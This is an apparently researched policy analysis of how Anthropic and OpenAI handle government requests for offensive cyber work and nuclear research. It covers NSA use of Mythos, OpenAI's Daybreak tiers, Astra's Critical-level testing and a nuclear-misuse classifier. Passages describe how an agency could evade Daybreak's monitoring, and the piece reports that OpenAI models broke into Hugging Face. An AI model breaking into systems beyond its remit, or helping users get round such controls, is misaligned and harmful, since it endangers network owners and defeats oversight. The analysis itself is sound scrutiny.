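In early June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* notes that the newspaper cited people familiar with the arrangement. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the engineers were adapting the model and supporting its use, and the NSA could use it to break into networks in China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations.

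Curry (2026) describes the same report more cautiously in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Curry writes that the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and had now begun to explore offensive uses, though it was unclear whether any live operation had involved the model. The two versions are closer than they look, because an agency could support an offensive operation without using Mythos in the break-in itself. It could use the model on its own machines to find a flaw and build an exploit, then leave the break-in to human operators.

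The New York Times returned to the subject on 16 August. According to a summary by the Russian news site SecurityLab, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (2026), the newspaper's sources said that the NSA had permission to use several versions of Mythos experimentally. It was checking the defences of US military networks and looking for weak points in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* instead describes the agency as evaluating the model's *ability* to find such weaknesses, which might never lead to an intrusion. Both outlets were summarising the same article, so neither account confirms the other.

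The Financial Times and the New York Times agree that the NSA's interest in Mythos extends to foreign networks, and this is probably true. There is much weaker evidence that the agency has used the model to help break into one.

### How parts of the NSA lost access

In June, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, citing national security, and the company had to pull back the release of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two anonymous people told Defense One that some NSA analysts then learned they would lose Mythos (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). One of the two thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

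The NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, also lost access to Mythos. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the teams' authority to use it had come through Project Glasswing. If so, at least part of the NSA's use began under a programme for defenders, and the classified contract would have been a separate way to get the same technology.

The red teams' work had already caused a public misunderstanding. Senator Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Rudd had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems "in hours". The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) and many others repeated the remark. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work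 was an authorised exercise on internal networks. Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems during a test. The flaws therefore seem real, but the claim about speed and scale depends on Warner's memory of a conversation. Red teams may also start out knowing things about a network that a foreign attacker would not.

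The administration had lifted the restrictions by late August, when Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, spoke on the record at an industry event in Maryland. Kosiba said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. He mentioned extensive conversations with frontier developers but didn't name them or say which models the NSA was using or whether it had received an unreleased one. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government network, or borrowing a model to test classified systems.

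In September, the Washington Post reported that Rudd planned to reorganise the NSA around five new bodies, including one for artificial intelligence and one for China. *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who warned that continued US infiltration could erode trust between the two countries.

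### Does the reported use fit Anthropic's rules?

Anthropic published its first exception for government agencies in 2024, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The exception let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The other restrictions in the company's usage policy remained, including the one on "malicious cyber operations". The exception applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the tier below ASL-3 in Anthropic's safety framework.

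The use that the newspapers describe goes beyond what Anthropic announced in 2024. The exception announced that year permitted the analysis of intelligence and left everything else under the ordinary rules. Hacking is a way of obtaining messages, not of analyzing those an agency already has. Anthropic did not define "malicious", so one could argue that a lawful espionage operation isn't malicious, but hacking would still fall outside the exception.

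Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* is more specific about hacking and more open about government contracts. It forbids users from finding or exploiting flaws in a system, or gaining access to it, without the owner's permission. The user's intentions don't matter under this test, and China's foreign ministry would not give permission. The policy also forbids malware and hidden tools for long-term remote access, both of which spy agencies routinely use.

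| Reported NSA use of Mythos | Who reported it | Would the public rules alone allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the government's own classified networks to find weaknesses | An unnamed US official, and Senator Warner recalling a talk with Rudd | Yes, because the owner has agreed |
| Searching for flaws in Microsoft products | Press reports without named officials | Probably, on machines that the NSA runs itself |
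| Looking for weak points in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks | Unnamed current and former officials | No |
| Breaking into foreign networks | People familiar with the arrangement, with no known operation | No |

However, the same policy lets Anthropic sign contracts with certain government customers that adapt the restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must judge that the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate to limit the harms. The NSA describes its mission as providing foreign signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and data, and entering foreign networks is one way to collect it. Such a contract could therefore permit the last two uses in the table without breaking the policy. An earlier edition of the *Usage Policy* has the same clause, so Anthropic did not write it for Mythos.

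The reported use is consistent with Anthropic's rules only because the clause on government contracts is broad. It sets no minimum terms that every contract must include, and Anthropic alone decides whether the safeguards are good enough. In 2024, the company told the public what it had allowed and what it still prohibited. But the NSA contract is classified, so outsiders can't check whether it limits the choice of targets, bans destructive attacks or requires the agency to report the flaws it finds.

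Anthropic has said little to explain the arrangement. In May it declined to comment on the contract because the work was classified. The closest it has come to a public position is a statement to Politico, reported by Gizmodo, that it was open to the use of Mythos in offensive operations. The Decoder guesses that Anthropic probably sees no conflict with its values, because its demands to the Pentagon had always concerned the protection of US citizens. That guess fits the reported terms well.

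The engineers inside the NSA might also work as a safeguard. Half a dozen people on site could learn more about how the agency uses Mythos than remote monitoring would reveal. But their job is reportedly to make the model more useful to the agency, and it's unclear whether they could report misuse to Anthropic if the details were classified.

### The NSA as tester and customer

While the NSA was arranging access to Mythos, the White House gave it a leading role in deciding which models are dangerous. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling national-security agencies to create classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which systems are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and others. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30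 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order forbids compulsory licensing of new models. The White House later told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

A related directive from the same month required intelligence and defence agencies to form close partnerships with AI companies and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA must therefore both test hacking models and adopt them quickly. Rudd is responsible for both tasks, as well as for the military's cyberattacks and the protection of classified networks. In written answers published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), Rudd promised to keep "a strategic balance" between the posts of NSA director, commander of Cyber Command and national manager for security systems.

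The two jobs overlap because evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence that it is useful. If an NSA team tested a new model on a copy of a well-defended network, and the model found a flaw, built an exploit and took control without help, the team would have a reason to classify it as a covered model. A colleague who plans foreign intrusions would see a tool that can do weeks of expert work. That planner needs the ability to chain exploits, which is the ability that worried Cheng and colleagues most. Software owners benefit too. Curry notes that Mozilla used Mythos to help patch 271 flaws in Firefox.

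A dangerous hacking model isn't necessarily useful to a spy agency, though. A criminal who wants to shut down a hospital may not care about setting off alarms, whereas a spy agency usually wants to stay unnoticed for months. Nobody was monitoring the AI Security Institute's simulated network, so success there was stronger evidence of a threat to poorly defended companies than of an ability to enter a Chinese ministry undetected. The NSA would need further tests to learn whether Mythos can avoid detection. Public safety tests might never measure this, and the agency would have little reason to publish its results.

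Because it has both jobs, the NSA might be tempted to play down a model's danger to stay on good terms with a supplier, or to exaggerate it so that the model stays restricted and the agency keeps its advantage over foreign defenders who can't use it. The tests could also turn up zero-days in commercial software that the agency would rather keep than report. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has distorted a test for any of these reasons, and Kosiba's remarks in August did not establish that developers had begun to submit models.

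The secrecy of the tests makes such distortions hard to rule out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department that had reportedly tested Mythos in April, could have provided a public comparison. On 26 June, US Senator Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If those reports are right, the government reduced the public evidence about dangerous models in the same month it gave the NSA more power to assess them.

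Defenders of the arrangement mainly cite competition with other countries. A former senior official told the New York Times that giving up Mythos would amount to unilateral disarmament, according to SecurityLab, and Tom's Hardware reports a similar argument, that America's adversaries will use such tools anyway. Kosiba has warned of a Chinese threat "in every domain", as reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race*. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, told Defense One (2026) in May that a long feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic would become "a massive liability" for national security, though he did not think it had set the intelligence agencies back yet.

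America's short lead in AI is a good argument for letting the NSA use Mythos. Washington officials think China's best models may be only about six months behind, and Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the leading open-source models less than a year behind the frontier. If rivals will soon have the same ability, denying it to the NSA would protect foreign networks only briefly and leave American ones less tested. But the same short lead is a reason to report flaws quickly. If the NSA finds a flaw with Mythos this year and keeps it secret, a Chinese agency could find it with its own model next year, while American companies are still running the software.

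The NSA also has practical advantages as a tester. Its staff break into defended networks for a living, so they can tell a new kind of attack from an impressive demonstration, and they can try a model on classified systems that no civilian may enter. Kosiba also said that people at the NSA would always "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complied with the law. Such checks matter most for Americans' privacy, which surveillance law protects. They wouldn't address the conflict between the agency's two jobs, because the NSA could obey every surveillance law and still have an interest in how its tests come out. The executive order could reduce that conflict and keep the NSA's expertise by letting the agency run the tests but giving CISA or CAISI the decision on which models to cover. Currently, the NSA's director makes that decision with advice from the other agencies.

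## How have OpenAI and other developers answered government demand for hacking ability?

Anthropic's terms with the NSA are classified, but OpenAI has published much of its response to government demand. Daybreak, its trusted-access cyber programme, is for defensive work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. OpenAI's principles for national-security customers also leave room for offensive operations under other agreements.

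### What OpenAI's principles allow

OpenAI published its National Security Principles on 8 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), David Kris, a former head of the US Justice Department's national security division, helped facilitate the work and gave independent advice. The company also held listening sessions with its staff. The principles apply to all its present and future work for national-security and law-enforcement agencies, including an agreement it signed with the Pentagon earlier in 2026. OpenAI considers the bans in that agreement consistent with the principles.

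OpenAI's principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or official oversight. They do not rule out hacking, and they "do not categorically exclude" intelligence operations or offensive military operations. OpenAI rejects a general line between offence and defence because the same operation can count as either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects.

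The word "cyber" never appears in the document, so readers have to infer its position on hacking from the general rules. If an American agency wanted a model to break into a foreign ministry and copy its files, the surveillance ban would not apply, because it covers only people within a government's own jurisdiction. The ban on unlawful use probably would not apply either. OpenAI forbids help with war crimes, gross violations of human rights, and breaking "the laws that govern public authority", which most naturally means the legal limits on the agency itself. Nearly all espionage breaks the law of the country it targets, so OpenAI could hardly have meant to forbid that while leaving intelligence operations open.

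The rule on human judgment would restrict some kinds of hacking more than others. It covers decisions with direct consequences for an identifiable person's rights, liberty or safety, and it treats the use of force as a critical case. People don't have to approve every action, even when force is used, but they must decide what type of target a system may engage, for how long and over what area. A model that chose its own route through the ministry's network could probably comply if officers had picked the ministry and set the limits. An attack that cut off a city's electricity could endanger lives, so OpenAI would have much stronger grounds to insist on close human control. The principles don't define when a cyberattack counts as force, and governments disagree about it.

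OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies, because it fears that power will shift towards authoritarian states if only they have advanced AI. Even for allies, it will consider how democratic the country is, how well it protects individual rights and who oversees its agencies. These criteria come closer to a rule about who may hold a capability than anything in the company's Preparedness Framework, though they take little account of how dangerous the model is. OpenAI promises to weigh "the specific risks of the proposed deployment" but sets no stricter test for a model that finds zero-days than for one that summarises reports.

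The principles never mention the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's August follow-up, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), mentions it only to explain that advanced models go through a rigorous review before deployment. The link is clearer in a 2025 document on OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and adopt the company's models. It says that some models might present risks under the framework that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments". On that view, the framework could block a deployment that the principles would allow. The 2026 principles contain no such rule, so OpenAI would have to judge a request to use Astra offensively under the principles and the framework separately, and outsiders can't tell which judgement would prevail.

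They may not learn much from later decisions either. OpenAI expects its rulings on particular requests to build up a kind of "case law", but promises to share the precedents only within the company. It also accepts that it may see little of what happens in highly sensitive environments. In return, it wants some official body to be able to oversee each powerful system, and the August follow-up offers such bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for OpenAI's products. That could help a legislature's staff reconstruct how an agency used a model, but it wouldn't give OpenAI the information it needs to enforce its own limits.

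### How Daybreak admits governments

OpenAI's vetting scheme for cyber work, Trusted Access for Cyber, now operates under the Daybreak name. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from April, sets the basic rule that more powerful or permissive models require stricter vetting, security commitments and monitoring. The plan includes "national security missions" among the government responsibilities the scheme should serve.

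Governments were early customers for OpenAI's cyber models. In April, OpenAI briefed federal agencies on GPT-5.4-Cyber and began briefing the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that the aim was to get the allies vetted and signed up. Nextgov's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the company was starting to offer the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the federal government. By 8 July, OpenAI had partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, and with EU institutions such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA. It separately described its work with Britain as a growing partnership on cyber and model testing.

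OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak's two tiers. Blue gives approved users a general-purpose model with looser cyber safeguards, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking fixes. Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, which they can use for advanced research and to test whether an exploit works. The first of these models was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

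SiliconANGLE reported results from an OpenAI benchmark that measures how often a model completes advanced cyber requests instead of refusing them. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, the Blue tier's version completed 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red tier's model, completed 95%.

OpenAI lets Red members use offensive techniques but restricts their targets. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* described this access as letting them "go on offense". On a help page, OpenAI permits penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development, but only on systems that customers own, operate or have explicit authority to test. An NSA team would meet this condition when attacking the government's own networks, but not when breaking into a Chinese ministry's, unless OpenAI accepted an agency's legal mandate as authority to "test" someone else's computers. That reading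 seems strained, because the same page describes Daybreak as a programme for defensive work.

To enforce these limits, OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, and its April plan calls for legal promises about how they will use the model and for duties to report abuse. Classifiers also check requests and answers, and OpenAI can downgrade or remove an account that misuses its access. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI promises that trusted access will not switch off monitoring or unlock the highest-risk kinds of help.

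An intelligence agency could get around these controls. It could install the same email software as a foreign ministry on its own machine, use Daybreak to find a flaw and build an exploit, and later use the exploit against the ministry. Every request would concern the agency's own computer. OpenAI's monitors look for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together, but legitimate red teams do this too. The rule limits where customers may test an exploit, but OpenAI has no control over what they do with it afterwards.

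### Ukraine, NATO and the Pentagon

OpenAI gives Ukraine narrower access. On 23 September, it offered the country Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure, working with the Ministry of Digital Transformation. Ukraine has a clear need for defence, since its incident-response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in the previous year, including attacks on hospitals and the energy sector. Ukraine also has hackers who attack Russian systems, and working through a civilian ministry keeps the tools at some distance from them. But OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company would know if the ministry shared an exploit with the armed forces.

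NATO's access became public on 17 November. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes an arrangement with the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. The agency gives NATO's core institutions access to advanced cyber models to help protect those networks. These institutions have used up to 300 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a month. The figure is evidence of heavy use but not of how many flaws NATO has fixed, because a model uses many tokens when it rereads a large body of code at every step.

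NATO personnel have also practised with the tools. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise that month with OpenAI's help. *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (Fox and Lion, 2026) identifies the exercise as Crossed Swords in Tallinn and adds that participants used Daybreak to build agents "for cyber operations", with an emphasis on human oversight. Crossed Swords began as training for red teams. Daybreak's rules allow attacks on a practice network because the organisers have agreed to them, but people who learn to direct AI agents in such attacks have learned much of what they would need to attack a real network.

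OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon does not limit the military to defensive uses. Its announced bans concern domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, none of which covers ordinary hacking abroad. OpenAI relies instead on controlling the technology. It serves the models from the cloud, involves its own security-cleared staff and says it retains "full discretion over our safety stack". It will not supply models with the guardrails off, according to AI Spectrum India's *OpenAI signs guardrailed AI deployment agreement with U.S. Department of War*.

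| Arrangement | Confined to defence? | How OpenAI enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Yes | Identity checks, remaining refusals, monitoring |
| Daybreak Red | Yes, though it allows attacks on systems the user may test | Separate approval, conditions on targets, monitoring |
| Ukraine | Yes, and only for civilian infrastructure | Daybreak's controls, with access through a civilian ministry |
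| NATO | Yes, by its stated purpose | Daybreak's controls, with access through NATO's own agency |
| Pentagon agreement | No | Contractual bans on other uses, cloud access, cleared staff, OpenAI's control of the safeguards |

When OpenAI announced the Pentagon agreement, it criticised other developers for having "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in national-security work and relying mainly on usage policies. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6-Cyber weakens that criticism, because it completes almost everything the public version refuses. OpenAI can reply that it still monitors Red users and restricts their targets. But it also has the discretion to loosen its safeguards, so the Pentagon agreement could support offensive work if the company chose to allow it. OpenAI has announced no deal in which a government uses its models to break into foreign networks.

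### Astra from first warning to release

Astra strained these arrangements more than any earlier model had. On 7 August, OpenAI warned that the model might have reached the Critical level and announced that it was isolating Astra's test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the encryption of its weights. It paused work that didn't meet these requirements. If its monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alerted the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected the teams to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

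The Critical threshold caused only some of the pausing that summer. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, although the break-in had shown how urgent they were. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under stricter security rules. Because the two causes overlapped, the episode is only modest evidence that reaching a threshold will make a developer slow down.

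In the expert-led tests behind the final classification of 1 September, OpenAI's staff supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra received the source code of a widely used browser, common research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the task). It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the released browser's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

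Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold requires success against many hardened systems, so the classification depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests. It still looks reasonable, because the browser and the operating system were both serious targets and wrongly rating Astra below Critical would have been the more dangerous error.

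On Irregular's smaller exercises, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% of the time at evading detection. If its evasion rate is similar in real networks, an intelligence agency would still need human operators to do much of the work after the break-in, when the agency most needs to stay hidden.

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September with most of this ability behind refusals and filters. In OpenAI's tests of security tasks, the default version completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw is real, while the version with Daybreak Blue access completed 92%. For red-teaming tasks, Blue access raised the rate from 7.4% to 76.9%. But on the benchmark of advanced cyber requests, Astra with Blue access completed only 3.5%, compared with 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model from the previous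 generation. At launch, an agency that wanted few refusals would therefore have found Red more useful than Astra, even though Astra was OpenAI's most capable model.

### Which governments got Astra early?

The US government got Astra earlier than the public and with fewer restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to let relevant government agencies test the model. *Altman setzt auf mehr Regierungsaufsicht während AI schneller wird*, AInauten's summary of an Axios report, says that before the release OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process". *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), citing a company briefing, reports that the government was also among the small group of "alpha testers" with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities.

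OpenAI described the alpha testers as people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, and declined to name them. Some were private companies, so there is no evidence that the government received a less restricted version than the companies did. The NSA would be an obvious candidate because it helps decide which models need classified testing, but OpenAI did not identify any agency. It is also unknown whether an allied government took part.

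A week after the release, OpenAI widened government access again. Its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) sets out an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Every verified federal, state, local or tribal government body will be approved for Blue at half the usual price and can request Red at the full price. The agreement runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI did not say whether Blue would give all these bodies Astra's advanced cyber abilities from the start.

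That approval covers a city water department and, on its face, a military hacking unit. Verification confirms that each is a government body, but the two have very different reasons to want an exploit. Approving a whole class of users in advance makes it harder for OpenAI to argue, as its framework requires, that the people it trusts won't cause severe harm. It still has stronger grounds for that argument at the Red tier, where agencies have to ask for access.

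### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Much less is public about how other large developers answer requests for offensive cyber work. Of the four companies' 2025 safety frameworks, only xAI's provided for government access, and it did not mention offensive operations. Those omissions don't establish what any of the four would say in a negotiation. A company could still refuse such work in its contracts or accept it under a classified agreement.

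OpenAI's condition for Daybreak users is nearly the same as the rule on owners' permission in Anthropic's usage policy, and both companies leave room for a government to negotiate an exception. OpenAI has been more open about that possibility, but only Anthropic's model has appeared in press reports of offensive work at the NSA.

### Can OpenAI help defenders without helping attackers?

The main objection to all these programmes is that a model able to find flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers. OpenAI accepts that premise in Astra's system card.

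OpenAI's reply, in its April action plan, is mostly about timing. The company expects rivals and open-source developers to reproduce these abilities before long, so attackers would get them even if most defenders were denied them. It wants trusted defenders to use the time before then to fix their systems. It rejects confining such models to "a very small number of approved partners", roughly what Anthropic had done with Mythos that month. Five months later, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced abilities to a small group. It always meant to widen access, so this was not a full reversal, but it suggests that in April OpenAI underestimated how cautious it would want to be with a Critical model.

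Some evidence supports the reply. Fox and Lion report that ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and that fixes for all four are now public. In a wider review that used several companies' models on 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible problems. Refusing to help defenders also has drawbacks. According to Forlini, Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model after the July attack because Anthropic's models had refused to help. A defender who does that still gets help, but no developer monitors the work.

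The timing argument is weaker as a case for giving many defenders the most dangerous models. OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense*, an open letter from the industry, recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. If that advice is sound, a hospital or a small town could do most of its defensive work without a model at the Critical level. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and a utility that can't take its control system offline to install a fix gains little from learning about another flaw.

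The argument also does not deal with a government that both defends and attacks. Giving a hospital a head start is fairly safe because hospitals have no reason to break into other people's networks. An intelligence agency could use the same head start to collect exploits, and it would still pass OpenAI's checks on identity and ownership. For governments, OpenAI argues instead that democracies should not lack tools that their adversaries use. That may well justify helping an ally to spy, but it is a political argument about who should have power, and it does not ensure that the flaws will get fixed.

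OpenAI could narrow this gap by requiring Daybreak users to report the flaws they find in other people's software to its maintainers within a fixed time. This would take little away from agencies that wanted the model for defence, since the flaws usually affect their own computers too. An agency that wanted to keep exploits would have to ask for a separate agreement, so OpenAI would know it was deciding about offence. The company already does this itself. After testing Astra on the browser and the operating system, it had the model write reports and patches, and promptly sent its findings to the maintainers.

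## How do developers treat government work on nuclear, chemical and biological threats?

Developers have kept tighter limits on knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons than on hacking, even for governments. The NSA has reportedly used Claude Mythos to look for weak points in foreign networks, and OpenAI's principles do not rule out offensive cyber operations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a comparable arrangement for chemical or biological weapons. Agencies can get a biology model that refuses fewer requests, but only for defensive work. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because OpenAI has supplied a model that US laboratories use in research on the country's nuclear arsenal.

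The law accounts for much of the difference. Spying on foreign networks is ordinary work for intelligence services, as is maintaining nuclear weapons for a few American laboratories. But treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, so no customer can lawfully use a developer's help with the last steps of making one, and the developer can refuse that help to everyone.

### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

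A developer can test a model's hacking ability on its own computers, but nuclear weapons knowledge is harder to test because the people best able to recognise a dangerous answer work with classified information. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal. The agency's experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it give out information that could help someone build a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they worked in a top-secret environment and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in one. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

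After a year of this testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs and kept its classification level low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it. The staff then used the list to build the classifier.

Anthropic says testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA had to protect secret information and the company had to protect users' privacy, so they used artificial test questions. Anthropic generated these from examples the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results, and the agency checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts.

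The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since its only mistakes were missed weapons queries, these figures imply that such queries made up nearly three-quarters of the roughly 300 prompts, leaving only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of those 80.

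This matters because almost all nuclear conversations on a public service are harmless. If one in a thousand were worrying, a false-alarm rate of 3% would produce about thirty false alarms for every worrying conversation caught. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the classifier recognises obvious weapons queries than that it avoids flagging students and engineers.

The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test questions from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for live use.

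The tests were meant to find out what Claude might reveal, and the classifier was meant to catch people misusing Claude. Neither was meant to help the NNSA with its weapons.

### Models inside the weapons laboratories

OpenAI's work with the NNSA's laboratories has gone further. In January 2025, it agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos shares the machine with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two main nuclear-weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) lists research on disease, energy and physics among the planned uses, along with a nuclear security programme to reduce the risk of war and secure weapons and materials worldwide. For that programme, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its own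 researchers with security clearances.

Los Alamos officials have been more direct about weapons. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes how OpenAI brought its o3 model's weights to the laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards. By August, the laboratory had moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network so that scientists could use it for weapons research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats among the subjects of study.

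The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its scientists rely on simulations and on records from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that using AI to analyse classified data could help improve the weapons as well as maintain them. His examples were an explosive that would not go off if dropped, and parts that are cheaper and easier to make. The stated purpose at Los Alamos therefore includes weapons science, though it's hard to tell how much of this work depends on o3, because Venado could run simulations without a language model.

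OpenAI's later *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the work on Venado more blandly, as "scientific and technical research". That description is accurate but omits that the research includes nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's safety framework did not prevent the installation of o3 at Los Alamos. The framework has no High or Critical level for nuclear weapons, and the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology came out in July 2025, two months after o3 reached the laboratory. But OpenAI gave up the cloud control that it later emphasised in its Pentagon agreement. The weights are on Venado, a government machine with no internet connection, so OpenAI can review proposed uses beforehand but can't monitor them from its own servers. OpenAI has not said in its announcements whether this copy of o3 refuses questions about weapons, though a copy that did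 would be of little use to weapons scientists.

The laboratory could also make the model more dangerous than the version OpenAI supplied. If scientists trained it on records of nuclear tests, the new weights might contain secrets that the public version never had, and anyone who stole the weights would get those secrets too.

Anthropic's arrangement with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is broader, and its connection to weapons is less clear. In July 2025, the laboratory extended access to Claude to about 10,000 scientists and other staff. Anthropic listed uses such as fusion research, responding to nuclear or chemical accidents, and detecting biological threats sooner. It also said Claude would support research on nuclear deterrence and could help scientists analyse nuclear simulations. The laboratory's *AI at LLNL* confirms that it uses AI in modernising the nuclear stockpile, but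 does not name Claude. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any change to the model's refusals or filters.

| Work | Stated purpose | Testing, safety or weapons science? |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA red-teaming of Claude, from April 2024 | Find out whether Claude reveals dangerous nuclear information | Testing |
| Nuclear classifier, 2025 | Detect misuse by Claude's users | Safety |
| o3 on Venado, from 2025 | General science and nuclear security, according to OpenAI; weapons research, according to Los Alamos officials | Weapons science, among other research |
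| Claude at Livermore, 2025 | Research in many fields, including nuclear deterrence | General science; any part in weapons design is unspecified |

Claude was still available across Livermore in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Agencies had six months to phase it out. The Energy Department told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. On its face, that review could have reached the NNSA's safety partnership with Anthropic, which was meant to keep nuclear secrets from the public, even though the dispute that led to the order was about military use of Claude.

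### Why defenders need dangerous knowledge

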